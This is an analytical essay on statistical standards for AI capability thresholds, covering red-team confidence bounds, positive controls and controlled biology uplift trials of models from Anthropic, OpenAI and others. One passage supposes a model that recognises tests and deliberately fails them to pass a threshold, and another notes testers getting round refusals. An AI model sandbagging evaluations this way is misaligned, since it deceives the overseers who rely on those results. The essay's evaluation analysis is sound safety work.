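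Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, which covers a small update to Opus 4, uses the terms "lower bound" and "upper bound" for a set of computational biology tasks. These are performance levels that Anthropic set with help from outside partners, so they aren't confidence bounds either. A model that scores above the upper bound is succeeding at the task, and one that scores below the lower bound clearly can't do it.

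The choice of what to count can matter more than the choice of bound. On a set of questions about unusual biological engineering, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, plus or minus 0.08. When Anthropic took the best of 30 answers to each question, the score was 0.81. Anthropic prefers the average, because an attacker wouldn't know which of the 30 answers was correct. For hacking challenges, it counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 30 attempts, which makes sense because a hacker can usually tell whether an attack worked. A model that succeeds on 5 percent of attempts has about a 79 percent chance of meeting that standard.

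Anthropic's reasoning is weaker when it compares a model with its predecessor. The Opus 4.1 card lists as its most important observation that the model "did not show significant differences" from Opus 4 on the tests for ruling out the next threshold, but it describes no statistical test. The null hypothesis is in effect that nothing has changed, and smaller, noisier tests are more likely to miss a real difference. A series of small improvements could also cross a threshold even if no single one is significant. Anthropic gave this as a reason not to rely on the biological engineering questions as strong evidence that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

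Some of Anthropic's later decisions rest less on counted trials. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that most of the autonomy tests were saturated by then. Anthropic's judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for automating research therefore depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic's statement that the later Claude Opus 5 is not close to replacing its research staff is also an overall judgement.

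### When a test finds nothing

Red-team tests often produce no harmful output, but that doesn't mean the rate is zero. If a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction p of prompts, the probability that n independent prompts all produce harmless answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5 percent. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 prompts with no harmful answers, the harm rate could still be about 3 percent.

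Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, applies the rule to AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 harmful prompts. If a model gives no harmful output, the upper bound is 0.57 percent, or about 1 in 174. A developer using the upper-bound rule could clear the model if its threshold were 1 in 100, but not if it were 1 in 1,000.

Kaur also calculates how often a dangerous model would pass. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a run of 520 prompts would be clean 59.4 percent of the time. A developer needs 2,995 prompts to get this below 5 percent and 4,603 to get it below 1 percent. The largest of the eight public test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a run of 100,000 prompts would be clean 37 percent of the time.

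The approximation is poor for very small samples, but the exact formula still works. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic asked four of its researchers whether the model could completely replace a junior researcher, and all four said no. One condition for ruling out the threshold was that fewer than half of the participants said yes. If the four had been a random sample of the company's researchers, the 95 percent upper bound on the share who would say yes would be 53 percent. So the four answers met the condition, but they couldn't establish at the 95 percent level that fewer than half of all the company's researchers would say yes.

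Kaur's arithmetic is correct, but the harm rates are assumptions. Published estimates of how often leading models give harmful answers are sparse, and Kaur doesn't claim to know the rate for biological or chemical weapons. A given model's rate also depends on which prompts the testers use and what they count as harmful. A grader who flags borderline answers will find a higher rate, which takes fewer prompts to detect.

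### What a loss ratio of 100 requires

If the loss ratio is 100 and the prior odds are even, a clean result must favour safety by a factor of 100. By Kaur's calculation, this requires about three times as many prompts as the 5 percent standard.

| Harm rate of the dangerous model | Prompts for a 5 percent chance of a false clean result | Prompts for a loss ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 915 |
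| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 92,097 |

The last column also depends on the assumption that the acceptable model produces harmful outputs at half the rate of the dangerous one. The developer would need about half as many prompts if the acceptable model never produced harmful outputs, and about five times as many if its rate were 90 percent of the dangerous model's.

This assumption is a problem because even an acceptable model would rarely produce a clean run. In the first row, the acceptable model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 200, so it has only a 1 percent chance of a clean run over 915 prompts. The dangerous model's chance is 1 in 10,000, which gives the required ratio of 100, but the test would fail to clear 99 percent of acceptable models. The other two rows have the same problem.

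A developer can do better by allowing some failures than by demanding perfection. With 3,400 prompts, a dangerous model that gives harmful answers to 1 in 100 will produce about 34 of them, and an acceptable model with half that rate will produce about 17. If the developer clears any model with 24 or fewer, it will wrongly clear about 5 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly restrict about 4 percent of the acceptable ones. However, it would be hard to explain to the public why 24 harmful answers count as a pass.

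By the same reasoning, a single harmful answer can be evidence that a model is the safer kind. If a dangerous model gives harmful answers at a rate of 1 in 100, it should produce about five in 520 prompts. Seeing only one therefore favours the safer model by a factor of about 7, and a clean run favours it by a factor of about 14. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, a single harmful answer favours the dangerous model, but only by a factor of 1.5, and a clean run favours the safer one by a factor of 1.3, so a test of this size can hardly distinguish the two.

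All of this assumes that the developer cares how often something happens. For a usable weapons protocol, the developer may instead need to know whether the model can produce one at all, and one verified output is enough to show that it can. Kaur treats this as a separate question, on which prompts that fail to elicit the output provide almost no evidence if the output would be rare anyway. Developers have to decide which question a threshold is about before they choose a statistical rule. One of Opus 4.1's 30 attempts to train a simulated four-legged robot beat the threshold, but Anthropic still counted the model as below it. That is reasonable if the threshold means reliable performance, but wrong if it means that the model can do the task.

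### Prompts that resemble each other

The formulas assume that trials are independent, but test designers often write a few templates and produce many variations of each. A model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others, so the second refusal adds less information than the first.

Survey statisticians correct for correlated results with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. ρ is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if every prompt in a family gives the same result. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In one of Kaur's examples, families of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4. A test with 520 such prompts has an effective sample size of about 153, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of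 about 2 percent instead of 0.57 percent. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the correlation for the final figures.

Repeated sampling causes the same confusion. In its 2023 report on Claude 2, Anthropic said the model gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. Kaur calculates from this that the share of such prompts is between 0.33 and 3.09 percent. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the rate that matters to them is the share of responses that are harmful, which readers can't calculate from the report.

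The 29 attempts at the duplicate-finding task are an extreme case. They are a reasonable sample of Sonnet 4's performance on that task, but they all belong to one family of software engineering tasks. If success depended entirely on the choice of task, they would provide only as much evidence about software engineering in general as one attempt at a randomly chosen task. The bounds of 14.5 and 44.3 percent therefore make the estimate of this wider ability look more precise than it is.

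### Whether the testers could have found the danger

Failing to find a dangerous capability is reassuring only if the testers would probably have found it had it been there. They can check this with a positive control, a model known to have the capability. If they can't get the harmful output from that model either, their failure to get it from the new one is very little evidence that the new one lacks the capability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them.

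The control matters most for skilled red-teaming, where experts adapt each prompt to the model's last answer. Because the prompts depend on each other, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. In an illustration with invented rates, a campaign succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones. A campaign is then 9 times as likely to find nothing against a harmless model as against a dangerous one. If three separate campaigns find nothing, the factor is 729, which is more than enough when the loss ratio is 100 and the prior odds are even. For a harm that appears once in 10,000 ordinary prompts, the same assurance took 92,097 prompts.

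But a high success rate against dangerous models isn't enough. If the campaign also "succeeds" against 85 percent of harmless models, perhaps because the graders count textbook chemistry as dangerous, a clean campaign gives a factor of only 1.5, and the developer would need 12 clean campaigns. Kaur therefore objects to reports that give only the attack success rate.

Testers also have to run enough campaigns against the control, the model known to be dangerous. If they run 10 and all 10 succeed, the lower bound on their success rate is still only 74 percent. At that rate, each campaign that fails against a new model lowers the odds that the model is dangerous by at most a factor of about 4, even if campaigns never succeed against harmless models. This is still much stronger evidence than passive prompts provide, and a developer could afford the campaigns.

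### Errors that remain however many trials there are

Confidence bounds account only for sampling error. The most serious false negatives may have other causes, and a larger sample can make them worse by making the developer more confident in the wrong result.

Weak elicitation is one source of error. On a set of AI research tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.365, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440. Anthropic was still investigating why, but noted that it had mainly optimised the prompts and settings for the older model. All three scores were well below the 0.6 threshold, so the gap alone wouldn't have changed the decision. But nobody knew what the newer models would have scored with prompts designed for them.

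Models that underperform when they detect a test are harder to deal with. Suppose a model would succeed in 40 percent of attempts, but it recognises three quarters of the tests and fails those on purpose. The developer sees a success rate of about 10 percent. With 1,000 attempts, the upper bound is below 12 percent, so the model passes a 20 percent threshold even under the upper-bound rule. The longer test makes this error almost certain, whereas 3 successes in 29 attempts would have put the bound above 20 percent and triggered safeguards.

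Combining many different tests doesn't necessarily help either. Kaur points out that if a model makes a single decision to hold back whenever it thinks it is being tested, all the results reflect that decision, so together they can't contain more information about the danger than the decision does. A positive control also gives false reassurance if the control model doesn't hide its abilities but the new one does.

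The test prompts may also differ from the requests a model receives in use. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. That comparison covers only ordinary users, and nobody has published a large collection of real attackers' prompts. Without some reason to think the test prompts are representative, a clean result sets no upper limit on the harm rate in actual use.

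Finally, the right tests may not exist. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, made an early attempt to put this into a formal model. They place dangers on a scale from 0 to 10 and let a test sensitivity r(y) describe how well the available tests detect danger at level y. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test detects. The probability of missing the fact that a model has passed a threshold is then

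exp(−∫ r(y) dy),

where the integral runs from the threshold to the model's real level. In other words, what counts is the total amount of testing above the threshold.

In one scenario, the threshold is 5 and sensitivity is 0.5 at every level. By the time models reach level 10, the probability that testing has missed the crossing is e^(−2.5), or about 8 percent. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6 because nobody had the resources to write harder tests, the probability rises to about 40 percent. If the threshold lies well into the poorly tested range, the probability is more than 80 percent. Bova and colleagues chose these numbers only as illustrations. They also assume that a test for a danger beyond a model's real level always comes back negative, so their analysis has no false positives and can't be used to estimate how many unneeded safeguards extra testing would trigger.

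Even so, hard tests are in short supply. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes 50 percent of the time. The forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* reports a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR didn't believe that the top of the range reflected the model's real ability, but it had too few long tasks to establish a lower figure. Under the upper-bound rule, a developer with a threshold of 10 hours would have had to apply safeguards because of this gap in the test set.

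### What strict testing does well

Despite these limits, a significance test protects developers from mistaking noise for danger. Suppose a developer runs 20 independent tests on a harmless model and triggers safeguards if any of them is significant at the 5 percent level. The probability of a false positive is 64 percent. If the developer requires each test to be significant at the 0.25 percent level, the overall probability falls to about 5 percent. Someone who reacts to the worst of 20 scores makes no such correction and may mistake luck for danger. The correction also reduces each test's power to detect a real danger.

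The error rates also hold only if the developer fixes the rule in advance. A developer who keeps testing until the result is favourable, or picks the best-looking measure afterwards, no longer has a 5 percent error rate. This is a statistical reason to set thresholds early, as Gekker and colleagues advise. Anthropic committed to the 0.6 threshold for the AI research tasks beforehand.

Outsiders can check any of this only if developers publish the details. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, developed with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Under this standard, developers should state which results would rule a capability in or out, how many questions and runs they used, and how uncertain the scores are. They should also state what would have proved their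 conclusions wrong and whether they wrote this down before the test. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could follow it completely and still use a weak test.

Kaur's own reporting template also includes the effective sample size and the success rate on a positive control. But in nine public reports from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outputs and the exact number of trials, the minimum needed to calculate a confidence bound.

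## Controlled trials of whether AI helps people do harm

OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's similar one concern how much more a novice can do with a model than with other tools. Benchmarks don't measure this because they test what a model can do by itself. The most direct way to measure this is to give a model to some people and not to others and compare their results. Researchers have run only a handful of these trials in biology, and most were small.

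### How a trial measures uplift

Researchers assign volunteers at random to two groups. The control group can use the internet, and the other group can use the internet and an AI model. Random assignment should give the groups about the same skill at the start, so a large difference at the end is probably due to the model. The people who grade the work shouldn't know which group it came from.

The usual measure is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it, so 1 means no uplift and 2 means that success doubled. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend this ratio in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, and Anthropic uses it in its uplift studies. The ratio is hard to interpret when the control group's success rate is very high or very low. If 55 percent of the control group succeeds, the ratio can't exceed 1.8, because the success rate with the model can't exceed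 100 percent. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a warning that the model gives people a new ability, but in a small trial it could easily be luck. If 5 percent of people can do a task unaided, a control group of 25 has a 28 percent chance of containing none of them.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want a third condition in which the model works alone. Without it, researchers can't tell whether people and the model achieved something together or whether people just handed in the model's answer.

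The trials are small because they are expensive and somewhat risky to run. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes background checks, confidentiality agreements, supervised sessions and confiscated phones. In every trial, a new group of people also learns more about making biological threats, so OpenAI deliberately kept the number of participants low. Laboratory trials are more expensive still because they need equipment and take longer. In the largest one, 153 people spent a total of more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory.

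### Two trials from 2024

The earlier of the two, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), asked teams of researchers to plan a biological attack while playing the part of terrorists or other attackers. RAND, an American research organisation, ran the study using AI models from the summer of 2023. The 12 main teams had three members each, and each member could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two AI models. Eight experts in biology and security then scored how workable each plan was, on a scale from 1 to 9.

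Plans made with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, with a p-value of 0.64. The models could still have helped or hurt, since the team scores in the report give a 95 percent interval from a loss of about 1.25 points to a gain of about 0.8. The true difference would have to be around 1.4 points for a trial this size to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and the four internet-only teams differed from one another by up to 1.3 points.

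Mouton and colleagues thought that a team's make-up probably mattered more than whether it had a model. Two extra teams that had a model but not much experience of biology or AI got some of the lowest scores. Another extra team, skilled at getting around models' refusals, got the highest score. But its chat logs showed that its biology score came from careful reading of scientific papers. Its plan also didn't go through the final round of expert discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. One of the two models refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the web, so the trial partly measured safeguards rather than underlying capability.

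OpenAI's trial, published in January 2024, tested whether GPT-4 helped 50 biology experts with PhDs and 50 people with at least one university course in biology. In each group, 25 people had only the internet and 25 also had GPT-4. They worked alone, in one session of up to five hours, on five research tasks that ran from the first idea to the release of a biological agent. With GPT-4, the experts' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a 10-point scale, and the other group's answers scored 0.25 points higher. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

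Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warns that even calling the uplift mild may overstate it, because participants only had to find information, not make anything.

### Did the correction hide a warning?

OpenAI's finding that the difference was not statistically significant depended on how it handled multiple comparisons. It used the Bonferroni correction, which reduces the risk of false positives by dividing the significance level by the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participant would make 50 comparisons, so a full correction would lower the level from 5 percent to 0.1 percent. With 25 people per group, the lower level raises the smallest effect that a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting from about 0.7 standard deviations to more than 1.1. OpenAI said in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had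 tested only total accuracy, with no correction.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should have done that. The correction is meant for researchers who test many unrelated ideas and report whatever works, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. Marcus also pointed to OpenAI's count of the people who scored at least 8 out of 10. Among experts, a larger share of the GPT-4 group reached that score on all five tasks, which would happen by chance once in 32 times if each task were a coin flip. On the formulation task, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached it, compared with 1 of 25 without.

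Marcus is right about the main point. Correcting for false positives makes false negatives more likely, which is probably the wrong tradeoff for a trial meant as an early warning. OpenAI partly agreed, writing that false negatives may be much worse than false positives here and that standard methods are designed to avoid false positives. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to report p-values both with and without the correction.

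The supporting arguments are weaker. The same 25 people did all five tasks, so the results aren't independent. If the GPT-4 group happened to contain better biologists, all five would lean the same way. The split of 4 to 1 is the most striking of several comparisons, and even on its own, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 17 percent of the time if GPT-4 made no difference. Marcus also concludes that GPT-4 helps experts more than other people, but the trial can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of refusals. The experts used a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary one and spent time trying to get around its refusals.

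Neither method of testing shows whether 0.88 points is dangerous. OpenAI admitted it didn't know how much access to information would have to improve before the improvement mattered. Marcus proposed repeating the trial with more experts and a single test chosen in advance. That would settle whether the effect is real, but not whether it's large enough to worry about.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

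In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help people do the physical work. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI models. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using AI before learning which group they were in.

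Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

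The models were the best available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added when they came out during the trial. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was whether a participant completed all three tasks of the core sequence (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus).

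| Task | Internet only | With AI models | Ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.33 |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.06 |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.75 |
| Producing a virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.29 |
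| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.76 |

Only 4 people with AI and 5 without it completed the core sequence, and no task showed a significant difference in the full group. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 percent of those with AI grew cells, compared with 62.5 percent of the others (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues didn't correct for multiple comparisons, because they considered each task a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction for five tasks would require a p-value of 0.01, which this result misses, so the dispute over OpenAI's trial matters here too. Leaving out people who missed sessions also weakens the comparison, because AI may have affected who kept coming.

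Results on the intermediate steps suggest that AI did help. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. But the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and supplies for the assembly task. The AI group placed its first order for materials sooner, but it ordered the correct materials at about the same rate as the other group. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

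### What the null result can exclude

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish the core sequence, and sized the trial to have 90 percent power to detect that gap. The tasks were much harder than expected, and only 6.6 percent of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, the researchers calculate, the trial had about 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73 percent power to detect a tripling. Detecting a doubled success rate with 90 percent power would have required roughly 350 people per group.

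At 36 percent power, a trial misses a real doubling 64 percent of the time. If AI has no effect, the trial gives a non-significant result at least 95 percent of the time. A non-significant result alone is therefore very weak evidence, favouring no uplift over doubled odds by a factor of only about 1.5. The actual counts, 4 of 77 and 5 of 76, favour no uplift over a doubled success rate by a factor of about 2.6, if the unaided success rate under each hypothesis is set to the value that best fits the data.

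The same trial is strong evidence against a very large effect. If AI multiplied success by five, the trial would have detected it about 99 percent of the time, and the observed counts are about 39 times as likely under no uplift as under a fivefold uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold uplift as their example of the smallest effect that might be a safety concern, and ask for at least 95 percent power to detect it. The trial was large enough to meet that standard, but far too small to detect a doubling reliably.

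Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend replacing the claim of "no significant difference" with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. The 95 percent interval for the core sequence has an upper limit of 2.62, so the trial rules out a tripling but not a doubling.

### One trial under four standards

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which updates a prior with the data to give probabilities for effects of different sizes. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimates an uplift of 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability of some uplift (a value above 1). For the core sequence, it estimates an uplift of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 77.8 percent probability of some uplift.

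Applying a capability threshold requires an estimate of the probability that uplift exceeds some dangerous level. Hong and colleagues don't give this probability for levels above 1, but we can estimate it from their intervals if we assume that the logarithm of the uplift follows a bell curve. This method gives 78 and 85 percent for the chance of any uplift, close to the published figures, so it is probably adequate for moderate effects. Its estimates of the chance of a tripling depend heavily on the assumed shape and could easily be several times too high or too low.

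The table also shows how large the loss ratio, L, must be to justify safeguards under the rule that the probability of danger must exceed 1/(1 + L). The first row uses the published probabilities, and the other rows are approximations.

| Uplift considered dangerous | Probability, core sequence | Safeguards if L is above | Probability, typical task | Safeguards if L is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
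| Above 1 | 78% | 0.3 | 86% | 0.2 |
| Above 1.5 | 30% | 2.3 | 41% | 1.4 |
| Above 2 | 7% | 12 | 13% | 7 |
| Above 3 | 0.3% | about 330 | 0.9% | about 110 |

A developer relying on this trial and the usual significance test would apply no safeguards, because the p-value for the main outcome is 0.76 and the AI group did slightly worse.

Under the balance of evidence standard, whether this trial alone would trigger safeguards depends on how large an effect the developer counts as dangerous. It's more likely than not that AI gives novices some help, but also more likely than not that it doesn't double their success. A developer would therefore apply safeguards if its threshold were "any uplift", but not if it were a doubling. In practice, applying this standard also means considering other evidence.

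On this evidence, the rule-out standard would trigger safeguards if a twofold uplift is dangerous, because both intervals for the core sequence extend past 2, but not if the dangerous level is threefold or fivefold. The standard may therefore be less strict than it sounds, provided the developer states how much uplift it's trying to rule out.

With a loss ratio of 10, the developer applies safeguards once the probability of danger reaches 9 percent. If a twofold uplift counts as dangerous, the typical-task estimate of 13 percent is above that threshold and the core-sequence estimate of 7 percent is below it. The core sequence seems the better choice, since someone who completes one task but not the next has no virus. The developer also can't multiply the typical-task uplift over three tasks, because that would give about 2.9, more than twice the 1.32 that the same analysis gives for the three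 tasks together.

The decision also depends on how likely the developer thought uplift was before the trial. Suppose it considers only two possibilities, no uplift and a doubling, and uses only the counts for the core sequence. If it initially thought them equally likely, the probability of a doubling is now about 28 percent, and at a loss ratio of 10 it should apply safeguards. If it initially gave a doubling a 5 percent chance, the probability is now about 2 percent, which is too low to justify safeguards at that loss ratio.

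The storyline approach looks at where the novices got stuck. Most people with AI learned to grow cells, but few assembled the DNA correctly, partly because the models made errors. Mid-2025 models therefore didn't reliably get novices past this step. This is weak evidence about later models, but from it a developer knows to check next whether its new model still makes those errors.

### Why the combined estimate deserves less trust

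Hong and colleagues disclose that they chose the Bayesian analysis after seeing the results. Researchers who choose an analysis at that stage may favor the one with the more interesting answer, perhaps without meaning to, so the usual error rates no longer apply.

The researchers also changed the planned analysis by lowering the pass mark for producing a virus and switching to a statistical test better suited to small counts. They made both changes before they knew who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen either one to favour the AI group or the internet group.

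The combined estimate also depends on assumptions that the simple comparison doesn't need. For the core sequence, the AI group's observed success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, but the Bayesian model estimates a ratio of 1.32. Its estimate is higher because so few people finished the sequence that the model also draws on results from other tasks, where people with AI mostly did better. That's reasonable if AI helps by similar amounts across tasks, but less so if it helps people grow cells and misleads them when they assemble DNA, which is roughly what the participants' conversations with the AI suggest.

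The estimate of a modest uplift is probably the best single reading of the trial. Hong and colleagues compared four versions of the model and chose the one that best predicted data left out of the fitting, which is better than choosing the one with the largest effect. The other versions gave similar overall estimates. Only nine people achieved the main outcome, too few to settle the question by that outcome alone. Even so, a developer shouldn't let its decision depend on whether the probability of a doubling is 7 percent or 13 percent.

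### Larger effects on a computer

The effects are much larger when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87). They worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The protocol-writing study that CSIS describes found that AI increased the odds of success by a factor of 4.7.

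If the capability threshold were a doubling of performance on these problems, Zhang's result would trigger safeguards under both the significance test and the rule-out standard, because the bottom of the interval is above 2. So the choice of task can matter more than the choice of standard. The developer has to decide whether answering hard biology questions is itself dangerous or only a sign that a person could do the work.

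Several differences in design probably contribute to the gap. On a computer, a participant can submit the model's answer unchanged, and in Zhang's study the models working alone often did better than novices using them. In the laboratory, participants had to produce physical results, such as a dish of living cells. The core laboratory sequence also required success at every task. To complete the DNA task, a participant had to match two target sequences with only minor differences allowed, and partial success did not count towards the main outcome.

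The ratios aren't comparable either. In the laboratory, more than half the control group learned to grow cells, so AI couldn't have doubled the success rate on that task. Questions that few people can answer unaided leave room for a much larger ratio. A fourfold increase in odds is also a smaller change than a fourfold increase in the success rate. If 20 percent of people succeed unaided, multiplying the odds by four raises the success rate to 50 percent, while multiplying the rate itself by four raises it to 80 percent.

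Both kinds of trial may underestimate what a determined person could do. Models often beat the novices they were helping, and Zhang takes this as a sign that the novices weren't getting the most out of the models. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to look at, although several tasks depended on seeing whether something had gone wrong. People who used AI more didn't do significantly better, so extra use alone may not be enough. The laboratory trial may also overestimate what an attacker could do, because it supplied equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain.

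Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 also includes an uplift trial. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise the existing company studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, for small samples, missing control conditions and methods too different to compare.

Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and the companies have since released several newer generations of models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that AI could do. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier trials, and running another trial only when the prediction is worrying or as a spot check. That would save time, but there are too few comparable trials to fit such a formula, and the laboratory trial shows that good benchmark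 scores can be a poor guide to success in the laboratory.

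## Judging by the balance of all the evidence

When a developer decides whether a new model needs safeguards, it may have only inconclusive evidence, such as benchmark scores, red-team results, a trial of an older model and the opinions of a few experts. Under the balance of evidence standard, the developer considers all of this together and triggers safeguards if the model is more likely than not to be above the capability threshold. Courts have long used this standard, and climate scientists have argued for years about whether to adopt it.

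### From civil courts to climate science

In a civil case in the United States or the United Kingdom, a claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not, which generally means a probability above 50 percent. In a 2008 case, In re B, the UK's highest court held that this standard stays the same however serious the accusation or its consequences.

In American injury cases, claimants can link their harm to the defendant by showing that the defendant's conduct doubled the risk. If a chemical raises the number of cancers in a group from 10 to 20, half of the 20 would have happened anyway, so there is an even chance that the chemical caused any particular one. Likewise, if uplift from AI doubles novices' success rate, half of those who succeed with AI would have succeeded without it.

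The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used similar language in 1995, when it found that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on global climate. Its later reports used a scale on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent and "very likely" at least 90 percent. Its 2010 guidance for authors included "more likely than not" only in a footnote.

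Lloyd, Oreskes and colleagues (2021), in *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high*, want the IPCC to use that category routinely. They argue that scientists who say nothing until they are 90 or 95 percent sure can cause victims to lose cases they should have won on the evidence. Their main example is a 2019 assessment of tropical cyclones by Knutson and colleagues. Under the conventional standard, Knutson and colleagues had low confidence that humans had affected cyclone intensity in any ocean basin. When they tried to avoid false negatives and used the 50 percent standard, 10 of the 11 authors concluded that the strongest cyclones had become more intense worldwide since the early 1980s, and 8 concluded that human influence had contributed. These were personal judgements, so the counts measure how many authors were persuaded, not how probable each claim is.

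### Starting from "no effect"

*Assessing climate change impacts on extreme weather events* (Mann, Lloyd and Oreskes, 2017) uses a simulation to show how the conventional test performs with little data. Each simulated year at a given location is either active or inactive for some type of extreme weather. In an unchanged climate, half of all years are active. The paper also simulates a modest change, with 60 percent active years, and a strong one, with 75 percent, over 64 years at 100 locations.

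They compared two ways of learning from the data. The frequentist method keeps the estimate at 50 percent until the record for a location is significant at the 5 percent level, then switches to the observed frequency. The Bayesian method starts with a prior and updates it as data arrive. With the modest change, the frequentist method had rejected "no change" at only about half the locations after 64 years. With the strong change, it took 16 years to reject "no change" at more than half of them.

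After 16 years of the modest change, a location needs at least 12 active years to reach significance, which happens only 17 percent of the time. The estimate for the other locations stays at 50 percent, so the average estimate is about 55 percent, which reflects half the real change. The average Bayesian estimate is 58 percent.

But the Bayesian method is worse at a single location where nothing has changed. After 16 years its estimate is off by about 8 percentage points on average, compared with 1 point for the frequentist method. Mann and colleagues report similar errors for the two methods in an unchanged climate, but they measured error by comparing predictions with later weather. Weather includes chance variation that neither method can predict, which makes the methods look more alike. This weakness matters more to an AI developer with one model to judge, who can't average over 100 locations.

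Mann and colleagues also argue that scientists should use what they already know about physics. Suppose scientists are 90 percent sure that warmer, moister air makes a type of storm more frequent, but have no idea whether changes in wind patterns make it more or less frequent. There is then a 45 percent chance that both factors increase storms, a 5 percent chance that both reduce them, and a 50 percent chance that they oppose each other. If each factor outweighs the other in half of the opposed cases, there is a 70 percent chance that storms have become more frequent, even though the effect of the wind is unknown.

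The simulation didn't include this kind of knowledge, because its prior was centred on no change. The Bayesian method did better there simply because it gave a best estimate even when the result wasn't significant. To see what prior knowledge adds, suppose there are only two possibilities, no change and the modest change, and a scientist has 16 years of data.

| Rule | Active years needed | False positives | False negatives |
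|---|---|---|---|
| Significant at the 5 percent level | 12 | 4% | 83% |
| More likely than not, even prior odds | 9 | 40% | 28% |
| More likely than not, 70 percent prior | 7 | 77% | 6% |

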